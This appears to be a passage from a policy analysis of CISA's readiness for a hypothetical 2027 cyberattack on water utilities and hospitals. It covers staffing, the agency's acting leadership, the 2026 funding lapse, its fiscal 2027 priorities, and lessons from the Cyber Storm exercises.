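CISA is hiring again. In June, Mullin promised to fill about 600 jobs. By September, CISA had chosen about 250 people, who were waiting for security clearances, and many of them should be at work by July 2027. Acting director Nick Andersen wants infrastructure experts with broad knowledge, "people that can pivot from day to day", as Geller (2026) reports in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*. Hiring generalists is a sensible way to use a small staff when one attack hits water, power and hospitals together. But a water utility with locked chemical controls needs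 somebody who understands that equipment, and CISA might have to borrow that person from another agency or a contractor.

The developer's call at noon on Saturday could also fail to reach the right person. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know who at CISA should receive threat information. CISA was also not among the first agencies to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

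### A year of acting directors

Andersen replaced Madhu Gottumukkala, another acting director, in February 2026. Trump's nominee for the permanent job, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April. By 2 November, Andersen was close to the 210-day limit on acting service and Trump had not named another candidate, according to *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026). Trump nominated Michael LoSapio later that month. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had told Starks that he thought a nomination would stop the 210-day count, so Andersen may be able to stay until the Senate votes.

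Other senior posts also changed in June, when a CISA official left for the White House cyber office and set off internal reassignments, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*.

An acting director can still run an emergency response, and Andersen has support from both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee. John Zangardi, a former chief information officer at the Department of Homeland Security, told Starks that morale had recovered under Andersen. An acting director would be weaker in a disagreement with another agency. Montgomery argues that a Senate-confirmed director can compete better for CISA's priorities inside the government. CISA's head would need that standing on Saturday afternoon if the FBI wanted to delay the 52 calls to watch the gang.

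### What the 2026 funding lapse stopped

Funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapsed on 14 February 2026. CISA kept its round-the-clock operations centre open and continued responding to imminent threats and sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents. It cancelled security assessments for infrastructure owners, simulation exercises, training and international meetings, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Pushes Collaborative Strategy to Strengthen Cyber Defenses*.

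The lapse also forced CISA to cancel the town halls it had planned for 9 March to 2 April on the reporting rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026).

A lapse in July 2027 would therefore leave most of the first day's response in place, though some of the people doing it might be working without pay. A lapse in the spring could do more harm than was apparent then, because a water utility that lost its assessment in April might still have its remote-access software open to the internet in July, and its manager might never have spoken to anyone at CISA.

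### The internal plan of November 2026

On 2 November 2026, Andersen sent CISA's leaders a memo setting out the agency's goals for fiscal year 2027 and the information they need to meet them. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA will concentrate on risky links between different kinds of infrastructure, on disrupting major threats, and on weaknesses that many organisations share. Andersen told senior officials to keep these priorities in mind in every decision.

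*CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes what appears to be the same guidance. The guidance uses terms borrowed from military and intelligence planning to cover what senior officials need to know about major risks, the country's preparedness and CISA's ability to respond.

The work on links between industries could help a good deal in the hypothetical. Suppose one of the locked water utilities supplies two of the hospitals. CISA should send a team there before it helps a larger utility that has lost only customer records. Officials can make that choice within minutes if somebody has already mapped which hospital depends on which water plant. But the priorities won't produce more responders. *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026) describes an October strategy that includes a yearlong review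 of CISA's capabilities, and that review will still be under way in July 2027.

### What the Cyber Storm exercises found

Cyber Storm is CISA's national exercise, held every two years, in which companies and governments respond to a simulated attack. The ninth took place over three days in April 2024. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) describes a fictional group that broke into organisations through badly configured cloud services and hit the food and agriculture industry hardest. More than 2,200 people took part from their own workplaces, representing 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states, 11 other countries and more than 100 companies.

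Officials practised many of the steps in the hypothetical during an exercise. They scored the incident together, convened the Cyber Response Group and simulated activating a coordination group. CISA left CIRCIA's reporting duties out of the exercise because they were not in force. CISA found that participants did not understand the federal coordination arrangements well, eight years after PPD-41 created them.

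Several other findings bear directly on the July weekend:

- Many organisations had trouble working out whom to contact outside their own walls, and lost critical time.
- Players who reported an incident heard nothing back, which made them less willing to report again.
- Federal officials and companies agreed that the government spent too long deciding how widely to share information, much of which was already public or had come from companies.
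- Industry sharing centres sometimes passed a member's information to the government, which then asked them not to give it to other members.

The last two problems could do the most damage in the first version. If officials spent Saturday afternoon debating who may see the developer's list, they would waste their one big advantage. Participants recommended sending technical details as they arrive, without waiting for a full report. They also wanted a single agency to take the first report, with fuller reports to other agencies later.

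CISA drew these findings from observers' notes, questionnaires and debriefings, which reveal confusion better than they measure delay. The players also knew when the exercise would start, so the response to an attack on a holiday weekend would probably go worse.

Some of the problems date from the first Cyber Storm exercise in 2006. The federal response team found that it had too much information to track events and do deeper technical analysis at the same time, according to Route Fifty's *Cyber Storm exercise challenged coordination, communications* (2006). Participants also struggled to coordinate when the information was classified. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* found many of the same difficulties in the second exercise, and companies and states were still complaining about access to classified information in 2024. That is a poor record for problems officials had known about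 for 18 years. Their recurrence doesn't prove that nothing improved, though, because different people took part each time and exercises are meant to expose problems.

CISA planned its tenth Cyber Storm exercise for autumn 2026, with 2,000 infrastructure owners and operators. HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* lists AI among the threats that prompted it. CISA does not appear to have published any results.

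Other exercises in 2026 dealt with attacks by a foreign state. In July, House members worked through AI-enabled Chinese attacks on American infrastructure during an imagined crisis over Taiwan (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). After another simulation, the organisers warned that Washington must prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services without starting a war (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). In such a crisis, many of the officials in the July timetable would have a second emergency to manage.

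CISA could cheaply test the part of the timetable most likely to fail. It could phone 52 utilities and hospitals without warning on a holiday Saturday and count how many had someone on duty who was authorized to disconnect a machine.
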